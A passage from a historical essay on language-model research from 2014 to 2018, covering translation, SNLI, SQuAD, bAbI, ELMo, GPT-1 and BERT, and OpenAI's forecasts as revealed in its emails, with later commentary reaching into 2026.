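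These criticisms are good reasons not to equate a score of 90 percent on this test with human understanding. They are a weaker defense of the older approach, because programs with stored knowledge could have used the same shortcuts on the same test and still scored close to chance. Copied answers don't explain the early gains either. OpenAI's researchers searched GPT-2's training text for the questions and found only one whose answer the text gave away, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019).

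### What defenders of stored knowledge could still claim

The same GPT-2 results also gave some support to people who preferred databases. GPT-2 answered 4.1 percent of factual questions correctly without looking anything up, while systems that first searched a collection of documents got 30 to 50 percent right. Aristo also depended on search. In a sample of 30 of its mistakes, 17 occurred because the search had found no sentence that supported the right answer, and Aristo rarely got a question wrong when it found a suitable sentence. So in 2019 there was a strong case for keeping facts outside the model, where people could check and correct them, though plain text worked better for this than triples.

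There was also a case for formal languages, and it has become stronger now that language models write database queries and programs for ordinary software to run. The model that Zhao and colleagues trained in 2025 could learn from problems it wrote itself only because a computer checked the answers by running code. In Nvidia's 2026 tests, GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots better with a programming tool than without one. A program can also count, sort and compare exactly, which Aristo's language models could not do.

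This supports the defenders' view that exact queries and checkable facts are valuable, but not their view of how a machine would learn to use them. They had expected to translate sentences into queries with lexicons, grammar rules and purpose-built features. Models learned to do this much better by predicting text, even for words such as "daughter" that match no single relation. A language model can write the query that counts Tom Cruise's dramas, and a database can then return the exact number if it contains all the films.

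## Networks trained for one language task at a time

Most language researchers of these years worked on neither databases nor agents. They picked one task, such as translation or answering questions about a passage, and trained a neural network to do it. Between 2014 and 2018 they settled on a recipe:

1. Define a task whose answers a program can check.
2. Collect many thousands of examples with the right answers, usually by paying people online.
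3. Design a network for the task and train it on most of the examples.
4. Report how often it is right on the examples held back from training.

Training a network for one language task at a time applied the method behind AlexNet to text. Its successes included a much better Google Translate, and test scores rose every few months. Many researchers took the rising scores as a sign of progress towards machines that understand language.

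### Translation

Translation came first because human translators had already produced millions of sentence pairs, so nobody had to pay for labels. The standard systems translated phrase by phrase, and a language model helped them choose among the candidate results. Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, replaced all of this with two LSTMs. The first goes through the English sentence and turns it into a list of 8,000 numbers, v. The second starts from v and produces the French words y₁, y₂ and so on, one at a time:

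p(translation | source) = p(y₁ | v) × p(y₂ | v, y₁) × p(y₃ | v, y₁, y₂) × …

Suppose the source sentence is "The sky is blue", and the second network gives "Le" a probability of 0.8, "ciel" 0.9 after "Le", "est" 0.9 after "Le ciel", and "bleu" 0.8 after "Le ciel est". The probability of the whole translation is the product of these four numbers, about 0.52. A search program looks for the translation with the highest probability.

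Five such networks together reached a BLEU score of 34.8 on a standard English-to-French test, compared with 33.3 for a phrase-based system and 37.0 for the best system of any kind. Each network had 384 million weights, 18 times as many as the one Graves had trained on Wikipedia, and training took about ten days on eight graphics processors. Feeding in the English words in reverse order raised a single network's score from 25.9 to 30.6, probably because it put the first English words next to the first French ones.

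Sutskever and colleagues described the second LSTM in their translation system as "essentially a recurrent neural network language model" that also depends on the source sentence. The first big success of this approach was therefore a language model, though it could only translate.

A fixed list of numbers is a poor way to store a long sentence. Later systems kept a separate list for each source word and used a mechanism called attention, which decides afresh for every output word how much weight to give each source word. Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, combined attention with much deeper networks and split rare words into pieces, so that "feud" became "fe" and "ud". People fluent in both languages then rated translations of 500 sentences per language pair from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect):

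| Languages | Human translators | New system | Old phrase-based system | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 5.504 | 5.428 | 4.885 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.404 | 5.343 | 5.046 | 83% |
| English to French | 5.496 | 5.295 | 4.932 | 64% |
| Spanish to English | 5.372 | 5.187 | 4.872 | 63% |
| Chinese to English | 4.636 | 4.263 | 3.694 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.987 | 4.594 | 4.035 | 58% |

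The 60 percent reduction in translation errors that Google reported was not based on a count of errors. It is the share of the gap between the old system and human translators that the new system closed. From French to English, for example, the gap was 0.358 points and the new system closed 0.297 points, or 83 percent. The sentences were also fairly simple and came without their context, and Wu and colleagues warned that the raters did not always fully understand them. Even so, the new system was a large improvement to a product that many millions of people used.

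The same project gave early evidence that a test score can rise without the translations getting better. Google tried reinforcement learning with a reward based on overlap with human translations. This raised the BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average score from human raters went from 4.46 to 4.44. Google left this step out when it tested the system on its own data.

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English.

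### Inference from photo captions

Translation does not obviously test understanding, so other researchers looked for a task that does. In natural language inference, a program reads two sentences and decides whether, given the first, the second must be true, might be true, or must be false. *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference* (2016) quotes the view that a machine can't truly understand language without mastering this task, even if mastering it isn't enough. The reasoning is sound, because someone who understands "Two dogs are running through a field" knows that there are animals outdoors and that the dogs are not sitting on a couch.

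Earlier hand-labeled collections for natural language inference had at most a few thousand examples, too few to train a neural network. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave about 2,500 online workers captions of photographs without the photographs. For each caption, a worker wrote one sentence that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The resulting Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) had 570,152 pairs of sentences. Four other people labeled each pair in a tenth of the corpus, and for 98 percent of those pairs, at least three of the five labels, including the original writer's, agreed.

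A simple classifier based mainly on words and pairs of words got 78.2 percent right. By late 2017, the best single networks got more than 88 percent right.

### One question, step by step

The best-known data set of the period was the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it, citing ImageNet as an example of how a large data set can drive a field forward. They showed workers paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked them to write up to five questions about each and highlight the answers. They disabled copying and pasting to encourage workers to use their own words. The workers wrote 107,785 questions on 536 articles.

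One of the questions is "What causes precipitation to fall?" The passage describes precipitation as a product of condensation that "falls under gravity", and the answer is "gravity". A typical network for the task was BiDAF, which Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues (2016) presented in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*. It handles such a question as follows:

1. Every word in the passage and the question becomes a list of numbers, called a word vector. Part of it comes from GloVe, a ready-made collection in which words that occur in similar company have similar numbers. The rest comes from the word's spelling.
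2. LSTMs run over the passage and the question in both directions, so the numbers for "falls" come to reflect the words around it.
3. The network computes a similarity score for every pair of a passage word and a question word. It then turns the scores into attention weights, which add up to 1 for each passage word.
4. Each passage word receives the average of the question words' vectors, using these weights. More LSTM layers go over the passage with this extra information, so the numbers for "gravity" can reflect that a word close by matches the question.
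5. For every passage word, the network outputs the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there. It picks the start and end with the highest product.

The third step turns scores into weights the way SEMPRE turned the scores of its candidate queries into probabilities. Suppose "falls" scores 3 with "fall", 1 with both "causes" and "precipitation", and 0 with both "what" and "to". Then "fall" gets a weight of 0.73, "causes" and "precipitation" get about 0.10 each, and the other two get about 0.04 each.

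For the last step, suppose the start probability is 0.6 for "gravity" and 0.3 for "under", and the end probability for "gravity" is 0.8. The answer "gravity" then scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and "under gravity" scores 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The network only has to choose a start and an end, so it never has to generate words. Training raises the probabilities of the start and end that the worker highlighted.

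The usual measure, F1, gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. If the correct answer is "gravity", the answer "under gravity" contains all of it (a recall of 1), but only half of its words are correct (a precision of 0.5), so its F1 is 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

F1 scores on SQuAD rose at a remarkable rate:

| Date | Best system reported | F1 |
|---|---|---|
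| June 2016 | The SQuAD team's own classifier | 51.0 |
| Within about four months | An LSTM with attention | 70.3 |
| December 2016 | BiDAF, 12 networks together | 81.1 |
| November 2017 | A similar network with ELMo, 11 together | 87.4 |
| October 2018 | BERT, 7 networks together | 93.2 |

People scored 86.8 on the first version of the test and 91.2 on the later one. In January 2018 Microsoft and Alibaba each announced a system that gave exactly the right answer more often than people did, and news outlets reported that machines could now read better than humans.

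Rajpurkar's group estimated the human score on SQuAD from how well the workers' highlighted answers agreed with each other. A program can therefore exceed it by learning where workers typically start and stop highlighting, which has little to do with reading. The score also depends heavily on how it is calculated. *NewsQA* (2016) uses a different method and gives a human F1 of 80.7 on SQuAD, while SQuAD's own team had reported 90.5. By the lower figure, BiDAF had already reached human parity in December 2016, which hardly anyone would have believed.

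A second version of SQuAD added questions that the passage doesn't answer, and a program had to identify these and leave them unanswered. A system that combined several nlnet networks scored 91.7 on the original test, above the human score. On the new version, a single nlnet network scored 77.1 and people scored 89.5.

### A ladder of toy tasks

Facebook's researchers pursued language understanding more deliberately. In *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering*, Weston, Bordes and colleagues (2015) complained that a science exam question needs so many skills at once that nobody can tell which one a failing program lacks. They proposed 20 small tasks, called bAbI, each meant to test one skill. The group, which included Mikolov, described n-gram language models as far from truly understanding text.

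A simulated world, much like an old adventure game, generated the stories. Its characters walk between rooms, pick things up and put them down. Questions in the first task require one fact, such as where Mary is after she travels to the office. Questions in the second require two. To say where the football is, a program must combine the facts that John picked it up and that he is in the playground. Other tasks cover counting, negation, finding a route between rooms and simple deduction (sheep are afraid of wolves and Gertrude is a sheep, so Gertrude is afraid of wolves). A program trained on 1,000 questions for each task and passed if it answered at least 95 percent of new ones correctly.

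An ordinary LSTM passed none of the 20 tasks and averaged 49 percent. Facebook's own design, the memory network, did far better. It stores every sentence of the story separately, finds the one that best matches the question, then finds another that matches both the question and the sentence already found, and chooses an answer. An improved version passed 16 tasks and averaged 93 percent. It failed at counting, lists, relative positions and finding routes, and scored only 36 percent on the last of these. Its training data also marked which sentences mattered for each question, an advantage it would not have with real text.

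The tasks were good at exposing faults. A memory network that ignored word order could not tell "What is north of the bedroom?" from "What is the bedroom north of?" The tasks were much less convincing as a route to understanding. Weston and colleagues believed that a program that failed a task would also fail at real problems of the same kind, but conceded that one that passed them all might still be far from full reasoning. The simulation used about 150 words, so a program that passed every task would still have had to learn the rest of English and nearly everything that English is about. The project's only plan for teaching this was to add more tasks.

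Researchers still use bAbI for controlled experiments. *Balancing Synthetic Data and Replay for Enhancing Task-Specific Capabilities* (2025) adds synthetic examples to the tasks and notes that their small vocabulary may limit how far results generalize.

### Why the recipe was attractive

Building a dataset for one language task and training a network on it took little money or computing. The workers who wrote the questions for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, earned $9 an hour and were asked to spend four minutes on each of 23,215 paragraphs, so the questions cost roughly $14,000 in wages. BiDAF, a network trained on SQuAD, had 2.6 million weights and trained in about 20 hours on a single graphics card, while OpenAI Five trained for 180 days. BiDAF's lead author did most of the work as an intern at the Allen Institute for AI.

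Training networks for one task at a time also produced results quickly. The SNLI dataset came out in August 2015, and *Learning Natural Language Inference with LSTM* (2015), which appeared that December, mentions four earlier studies that used it. Because everyone tested on the same held-back examples, researchers could compare a new network's score directly with the others, and a one-point gain over the best was enough for a paper. A researcher with an idea for a better attention mechanism could find out within a week whether it worked.

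Language modeling had no comparable test of understanding. A model's perplexity might fall from 60 to 50, but nobody could say what it now understood that it hadn't before. A researcher in 2016 therefore had good reasons to prefer question-answering tests to language modeling. But the field risked mistaking higher scores on those tests for progress on language in general.

### Labels guessed from half the input

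In SNLI, the label depends on how two sentences are related, so the second sentence alone should not be enough to predict it. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on only the second sentence of each pair. It got 67 percent of the labels right, compared with 34 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied text, it got about 53 percent right, compared with 35 percent for the most common label.

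The clues came from how the workers wrote the sentences. To write a false sentence quickly, many added "not" or "nobody", or described someone as sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. To write a sentence that might be true, they added a reason or a purpose, which made it longer. To write a true one, they made the caption vaguer, so that a dog became an animal. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their example of a true sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the best clues that a sentence was true.

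The researchers then split the test examples into easy ones, which the half-blind classifier had got right, and hard ones, which it had got wrong. They retrained three leading networks on the full pairs:

| Network | SNLI, all | Easy | Hard | MultiNLI, all | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
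| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Gururangan and colleagues correctly concluded that the field had overestimated its success, but the table also shows that the networks had learned more than the clues. In the hard examples, the clues point to the wrong label, so a network that relied on them alone would have got nearly all of these examples wrong. The networks got about 70 percent of the hard SNLI examples right, so they must often have used the first sentence too.

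Cleaning up such a collection is difficult. If someone deletes every false sentence that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that a sentence is not false.

### One added sentence

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested SQuAD readers by adding a sentence to the end of the passage. The sentence resembled the question but did not affect the answer. For the question "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", whose answer is Prague, the method works like this:

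1. A program changes the names, numbers and some other words in the question. Tesla becomes Tadakatsu, and 1880 becomes 1881.
2. It picks a false answer of the same type, in this case Chicago.
3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Online workers correct the grammar, and others throw out any sentence that contradicts the real answer. What remains is "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881."

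Each sentence had up to five corrected versions, and the main test used the one that lowered a system's score the most. The average F1 of 16 published systems fell from 75.4 to 36.4. None was robust to the attack, including the 12 that had not been used to develop it.

People's scores fell too, from 92.6 to 79.5, but mostly because the test took the worst of several attempts, which gave them more chances to make a careless mistake. In a fairer comparison, which added one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the 16 systems averaged about 47. Jia and Liang also tested four of the systems with ten-word strings that were chosen by a search program and had no grammar or meaning, and the average F1 fell to under 7.

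The models had evidently learned to find the part of the passage that shares the most words with the question and take something of the right type from it. This works well in ordinary SQuAD passages, which have no planted sentence like the one about Tadakatsu. The held-back examples came from the same workers and the same kind of passage as the training examples, so a model could score as well with this shortcut as by reading. *Frustratingly Poor Performance of Reading Comprehension Models on Non-adversarial Examples* (2019) took the opposite approach and made the questions easier, a change that would be expected to help people. It also concluded that the models had overfitted their training data.

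To the field's credit, some of the people who found these faults had built the data sets. Percy Liang helped create SQuAD, and Samuel Bowman, who led the work on SNLI, was one of Gururangan's co-authors.

### Language models as a component

Even the purpose-built networks depended on learning from plain text. BiDAF used GloVe word vectors, which are learned from unlabeled text. When Seo's group removed them, the network's F1 fell from 77.3 to 66.8. Removing the attention from passage to question, the most valuable purpose-built component, lowered F1 slightly less, to 67.7.

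Word vectors have an obvious limitation. "Bank" gets the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, solved this with a system called ELMo, which uses two LSTM language models. One predicts each next word from the words before it, and the other predicts each previous word from the words after it. After training on about 30 million sentences, the models' internal numbers for "bank" differ between the two sentences. ELMo combines the layers for each word:

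ELMo = γ × (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + s₂h₂)

Here h₀, h₁ and h₂ are the numbers for the word at the three layers of the language model. The weights s₀, s₁ and s₂ add up to 1, and γ scales the result. Each task learns its own weights, while the language model usually stays fixed. Researchers could add the result to an existing network as an extra input and leave the rest of the design alone. It helped on all six tasks that the team tried:

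| Task | Same network without ELMo | With ELMo |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 81.1 | 85.8 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Who did what to whom | 81.4 | 84.6 |
| Which phrases refer to the same thing | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Finding names | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 51.4 | 54.7 |

CoVe, which preceded ELMo, took its word representations from a translation network rather than a language model. It added 1.8 points to the score of a question-answering model on the SQuAD benchmark. ELMo added 4.7 points, but to a different model. Training a translation network requires sentences paired with their translations, while a language model can learn from any text.

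### Every task as a question

Researchers using ELMo still had to design a network for each task. At Salesforce, McCann, Keskar and colleagues tried to remove that step in *The Natural Language Decathlon* (2018). They turned ten tasks, including translation, summarization, inference and semantic parsing, into questions about a text. To classify a film review, the network gets the review and the question "Is this review negative or positive?", and has to answer "positive" or "negative", as *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?* (2022) describes. For semantic parsing, the answer is a database query. Weston's group had already remarked in 2015 that nearly any task can take this form.

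One network learned all ten tasks, with no parts reserved for any single task. This training helped it learn new translation and named-entity recognition tasks, and it could do some text classification without any training examples for that task.

This was a partial step toward the way people later used language models. The instruction was now part of the input and written in ordinary words, so a user could in principle ask for something new without changing the network. But the network still learned mainly from labeled examples of ten tasks chosen by researchers, a small sample of what people do with language.

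### GPT-1 and BERT

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, April 2018) combined existing tests into one benchmark to encourage models that are not tied to a single task. Some of its tasks deliberately have few training examples, which favors models that have already learned something about language. That June OpenAI released GPT-1, which learned to predict the next word-piece and was then briefly trained further for each task, a step called fine-tuning. Google released BERT in October.

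*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) hid 15 percent of the word-pieces in a text and trained a model to fill them in. In "The glass fell off the … and smashed", the model can use the words on both sides of the gap, while GPT-1 would see only those on the left. BERT also learned to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text. It trained on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, and the larger version had 340 million weights. Fine-tuning it for a task added only a small output layer and took at most an hour on one of Google's specialized machines.

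The scores on GLUE use different measures, but higher is always better:

| Task | Training examples | Best earlier systems | GPT-1 | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (MultiNLI) | 392,000 | 80.6 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 363,000 | 66.1 | 70.3 | 72.1 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 108,000 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 92.7 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 67,000 | 93.2 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
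| Is a sentence acceptable English? | 8,500 | 35.0 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| How similar are two sentences? | 5,700 | 81.0 | 80.0 | 86.5 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? | 3,500 | 86.0 | 82.3 | 89.3 |
| Inference (older, small collection) | 2,500 | 61.7 | 56.0 | 70.1 |
| Average | | 74.0 | 75.1 | 82.1 |

GPT-1 beat the earlier record on four of these eight tasks and fell short on the other four, so its average was only about one point higher. This was more impressive than it looks, because the earlier records belonged to various specialized systems and GPT-1 was the same model each time. BERT then got the highest score on all eight tasks, whereas from GPT-1's scores alone it was still reasonable to think that specialized systems were competitive. BERT's official GLUE score, which includes a ninth task, was 80.5, compared with 72.8 for GPT-1. BERT also raised the record on SQuAD to 93.2.

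Devlin's group also reported a result that mattered more in the long run. Building a larger model now improved both text prediction and performance on tasks that people cared about. From the smallest model they trained to the largest, perplexity on hidden words fell from 5.84 to 3.23. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the news-sentence task rose from 79.8 to 87.8 percent, even though that task has only about 3,600 labeled examples.

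GLUE was misleading about whether to copy BERT or GPT-1. When Devlin's group trained a BERT-sized model to predict from left to right on the same data, it scored 77.8 on SQuAD, compared with 87.9 for filling gaps, which made next-word prediction look inferior. But every task in GLUE and SQuAD can be completed with a label, a number or a piece of the passage, so neither benchmark tests writing, which GPT-1's method does naturally and BERT's does not. The models that later became general systems used GPT-1's method.

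### The value of the yardsticks

Defenders of single-task training are largely right that pre-training proved itself on their tests. Without SQuAD, SNLI and GLUE, the case for ELMo and BERT would have rested on perplexity, which people had found unpersuasive for years. Work on labeled tasks also produced much of the technology. Attention and the Transformer, the attention-based network design that both GPT-1 and BERT use, came out of translation research.

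The need to measure progress justifies some parts of this approach better than others. Measuring progress takes a few thousand carefully checked examples, and SNLI's test set has 10,000. It doesn't require the 550,000 training examples or the dozens of networks that people designed for SNLI alone. The designs that lasted were mostly the general ones. Few people would now build a reading-comprehension network with BiDAF's particular layers, but large language models generally use attention.

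The tests were also flawed, and pre-trained models could still exploit the flaws. Bhullar (2023), in *Augmenting NLP data to counter Annotation Artifacts for NLI Tasks*, fine-tuned a small pre-trained model on SNLI and found that it still relied on clues left by the crowd workers who wrote its examples. Some of BERT's advantage on such tests may therefore come from finding clues better, but probably not most of it, since BERT improved results on every task in GLUE and different people had built these tasks in different ways.

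Researchers still use the old tests. *Lost in Inference* (2024), for example, evaluates large language models on the labeled examples in SNLI and MultiNLI.

Models for a single task are still in use in 2025 and 2026, mainly where the possible answers are known in advance and there is a huge amount of text to process. Typical uses are filtering spam, ranking search results and finding names in documents, which a small model does faster and more cheaply than a large one. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey of methods for sorting texts into categories, still explains how ELMo works. Developers now rarely train a single-task model from scratch. They usually fine-tune a pre-trained one, often a descendant of BERT, on their own labeled examples.

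## How results, forecasts and compute were read at the time

In OpenAI's goals and emails from 2016 to 2018, its leaders usually treated language as one project among several, and the route to general AI they described most often was self-play. These records suggest that OpenAI had not been heading for large language models all along, though it can look that way after GPT-1 and BERT.

### The goals of June 2016

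OpenAI announced its technical goals in June 2016, six months after its launch. The first was a way to measure progress, namely how well an agent achieves "its user's intended goal in a wide range of environments". This is close to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, with a user's wishes in place of the reward. The other three goals were projects:

- A robot that does basic housework, using hardware from another manufacturer.
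- An agent that carries out complex tasks described in ordinary language, and asks for clarification if a request is ambiguous.
- A single agent that can solve a wide variety of games.

OpenAI thought learning algorithms could eventually make a general-purpose robot reliable enough. DeepMind inspired its approach to games. In language, it saw promising supervised methods for translation and question answering, but none for holding a conversation, fully understanding a document or following complex instructions. It expected to need "new learning algorithms and paradigms" for language.

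The press was most interested in the robot. Vanian's 2016 news story for Fortune, *Elon Musk May Have A Robot Up His Sleeve*, mentioned language only in its last sentence. Vanian also took "off-the-shelf" to mean that OpenAI would design a robot for others to manufacture, when OpenAI intended to buy one.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, recalls asking his Harvard professors about AI research when he was a student. He saw that the usual approach to language relied on hand-coded rules and parse trees, which are diagrams of a sentence's grammar, and concluded that it would never scale to general AI.

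OpenAI was partly right about needing new methods. ChatGPT relied on the Transformer and a technique for learning from human preferences, both introduced in 2017. But Ilya Sutskever, later OpenAI's research director, had already trained a network in 2011 on what became ChatGPT's main training task, predicting the next piece of text.

### What the emails can tell us

Many of OpenAI's internal discussions became public because Elon Musk, a co-founder and early funder, sued the company. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines emails from the court documents with emails that OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself. More came out at the trial in 2026.

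Most of the emails about research went to Musk, who typically gave $5 million a quarter until he held back a payment in August 2017, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026). Musk was extremely worried about DeepMind, so people who wrote to him had reason to sound optimistic, ask for more computers, and emphasize projects that he could compare with DeepMind's. The two sides chose the emails for a dispute about money and control, so we can't assume that the emails are typical of what researchers wrote to each other. They also cover only one laboratory, and some passages are still blacked out.

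In February 2016, Musk wrote that he was surprised the field was taking so long to "figure out concepts", and suggested linking many neural networks together. Sutskever replied that concepts were only one of several unsolved problems. He listed learning without labels, transfer from one task to another, and learning over a lifetime, and added, "We're also doing pretty badly with language right now." He thought OpenAI could not build general AI because it lacked key ideas, and that large clusters of computers were well worth having but less important.

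### A failed attempt and a sentiment detector

Alec Radford, who had earlier reused part of an image-generating network to classify pictures, was by then working on language at OpenAI. According to a 2023 WIRED profile of the company, he first trained a language model on about two billion Reddit comments. The experiment produced nothing useful, but OpenAI let him keep trying.

Radford's next attempt used text closer to the task he wanted to test. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a type of LSTM on 82 million Amazon product reviews, or 38 billion bytes (one byte is usually one character). The network learned only to predict the next byte. Training took about a month on four graphics cards. The finished network averaged 1.12 bits per byte, a perplexity of about 2.2 (2^1.12).

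The researchers then tested whether the network had learned anything more general than spelling and grammar. After the network read a review, its memory held 4,096 numbers, which a simple classifier used to decide whether the review was positive or negative. On a standard collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 90.2 percent for the previous best system, a combination of 30 models. It needed only a few hundred of the 6,920 available labeled sentences to beat every earlier result.

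One of the 4,096 numbers was nearly as useful as all of them together for telling favorable reviews from unfavorable ones. It rose when the network read praise and fell when it read complaints. On a collection of longer film reviews, a classifier using only this number was right 92.3 percent of the time, compared with 92.9 percent for one using all 4,096. When Radford and colleagues held the number at its positive or negative extreme, the network mostly wrote favorable or unfavorable reviews, respectively.

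The network's training data had no labels showing which reviews were favorable. The network presumably learned to track this because it helps with prediction. After "I would definitely", an enthusiastic reviewer is more likely to write "recommend", and an angry one "return". This was early evidence that predicting text can teach a model something about what the text means.

The same paper gave skeptics good reasons to doubt the method would go much further. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, the network scored 95.2 percent, slightly below a simple classifier based on short word sequences. Multiplying the labeled examples by 10,000 raised its accuracy by only a little over one percentage point. It did clearly worse than earlier systems at judging how closely two picture captions were related. Radford and colleagues blamed the training text, since Amazon reviews rarely describe a restaurant's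 atmosphere or a turtle hunting for fish. Pearce thinks this diagnosis led them to use more varied text later. He also notes that they treated the text the network generated as something of an afterthought, because they mainly wanted internal numbers that would be useful for other tasks.

### Self-play in the summer of 2017

On June 12, 2017, about two months after the sentiment paper, Sutskever sent Musk the first of his regular updates. It covered computing, Dota 2, fast learning of new games, and robots. Its last major heading was "Self play as a key path to AGI".

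Sutskever called self-play among many agents "magical". He compared the agents to a group of children who always find each other challenging, and expected superintelligent machines to find each other challenging too. To stay ahead of the others, an agent would have to keep getting more intelligent, without limit. Simple rules could therefore produce very complex behavior, which he called getting "something out of nothing". The only language project he mentioned was the one in which agents invented their own signals.

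Sutskever left out the sentiment detector, although he was one of its three authors. He may have counted it among the "cool smaller projects" that he mentioned without naming, or assumed that Musk already knew about a published result, so the omission is weak evidence of his opinion of the paper. He seems to have named the projects he thought would persuade a funder to pay for more computers. He was asking for a tenfold increase in graphics processors within two months, and the sentiment network had needed only four processors.

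He had also changed his mind about the value of large clusters, and now attributed 95 percent of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly. Dota was probably the main reason. Lopatto and Lawler (2026) report Brockman's testimony that the first Dota bot trained on 16 processor cores, and that the team then doubled the cores every week and got a bot twice as good each time. "We kept increasing the scale, thinking this would peter out, but it never did," he told the court. Brockman was recalling events from nine years earlier, but Szymon Sidor of the Dota team made a similar point publicly at the time. He said in a November 2017 interview with Y Combinator that scaling up existing algorithms was usually the fastest way to improve the bot.

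In a June email, Sutskever expected to solve one-against-one Dota within a month. It took two months, so his forecast was good for a research project. In July he wrote that unconventional strategies could no longer beat the bot, but soon after its victory in August, players used such strategies to beat it.

Sutskever's forecasts on other subjects were much less accurate. He promised that within six months a robot hand trained with hindsight relabeling would solve a Rubik's Cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of balls. In July 2017 he said the physical robot would solve a cube in September. OpenAI published its cube result in October 2019, after two more years of work and with a different training method, and even then the hand usually failed the full test. He also expected to "completely solve" adversarial examples, which are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, designed to make a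 network give the wrong answer. He expected to do this by the end of August 2017, but researchers are still working on the problem.

### The three-year forecasts

On July 12, 2017, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a longer argument. He wrote that neural networks, among the earliest and simplest ideas in AI, had been right all along but had needed modern hardware. He thought AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took 7 to 10 days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments, so faster hardware would allow breakthroughs with larger models. He admitted that several key ideas were missing, such as how to use what a system had learned about counting to teach it multiplication, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough computing power.

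He then made several forecasts for the next three years, until July 2020:

| Forecast | By July 2020 | By late 2026 | Method behind the later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | No | No | Mostly pre-trained models with robot data, and reinforcement learning in simulators |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | No, for systems that learn | Yes | Language models with further reinforcement learning |
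| AI consistently wins programming contests | No | Close to it, at least | Language models with further reinforcement learning |
| Convincing chatbots | Partly | Yes | Language models with further training on human feedback |
| No system passes the Turing test | Correct | The forecast ended in 2020 | |

On robots he was plainly wrong. Even in 2026, GPT-6 Astra still struggled with precise control of force.

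The forecast about theorems is harder to judge. A conventional program called EQP had already proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996, so Sutskever presumably meant a system that learns. Such systems settled famous problems about six years after his deadline.

In programming, OpenAI's models solved all 12 problems from the 2025 world finals of the main university contest, while the best human team solved 11. A single contest does not show that the models win consistently. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote more cautiously in *Ten years* (2025) that the company had an AI that could do better than most of the smartest people at the most difficult intellectual competitions.

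Chatbots came closest to arriving on schedule. By the summer of 2020, GPT-3 could hold a fairly convincing conversation, though it often lost the thread. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and its success surprised its makers. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had paid about 200 people to test it, and that he had expected only the next model, GPT-4, to be a hit.

Sutskever did not write which method would produce each result, and he may well have had language models in mind for the chatbots. But he was specific about general AI, and thought that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment would have enough computing power for a real chance of producing it, if researchers knew the right algorithm. He expected them to find that algorithm within another two to four years, by experimenting in "a competitive multiagent simulation". Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the court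 in 2026 that the field was 80 percent of the way to general AI, as Lopatto and Lawler report. The models he now considers close to it came from predicting text, with reinforcement learning afterwards. He also told Stratechery that OpenAI had once expected a moment when everyone would agree that general AI had arrived, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

The hardware forecasts were too optimistic about speed and cost. In an email, Sutskever said he expected hardware for neural networks to become ten times faster each year for four or five years, or 10,000 to 100,000 times faster in total. Nvidia's leading chip of 2022 was only about eight times as fast at neural network arithmetic as its chip of 2017. He also thought OpenAI could build general AI with less than $10 billion of hardware. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $10 billion of chips from one supplier, Cerebras, whose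 designs he had praised in the same email.

He correctly predicted that researchers would use vastly more computing power and that this would bring large advances, but he was wrong about the dates and about which kind of training would use that power best.

### How GPT-1 began

In January 2018 Musk told OpenAI's leaders that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered with a three-year plan for custom chips, a huge data center and a better software team. He wrote that self-play among competing agents gave OpenAI a credible path for the software and had been "validated by Dota and AlphaGo".

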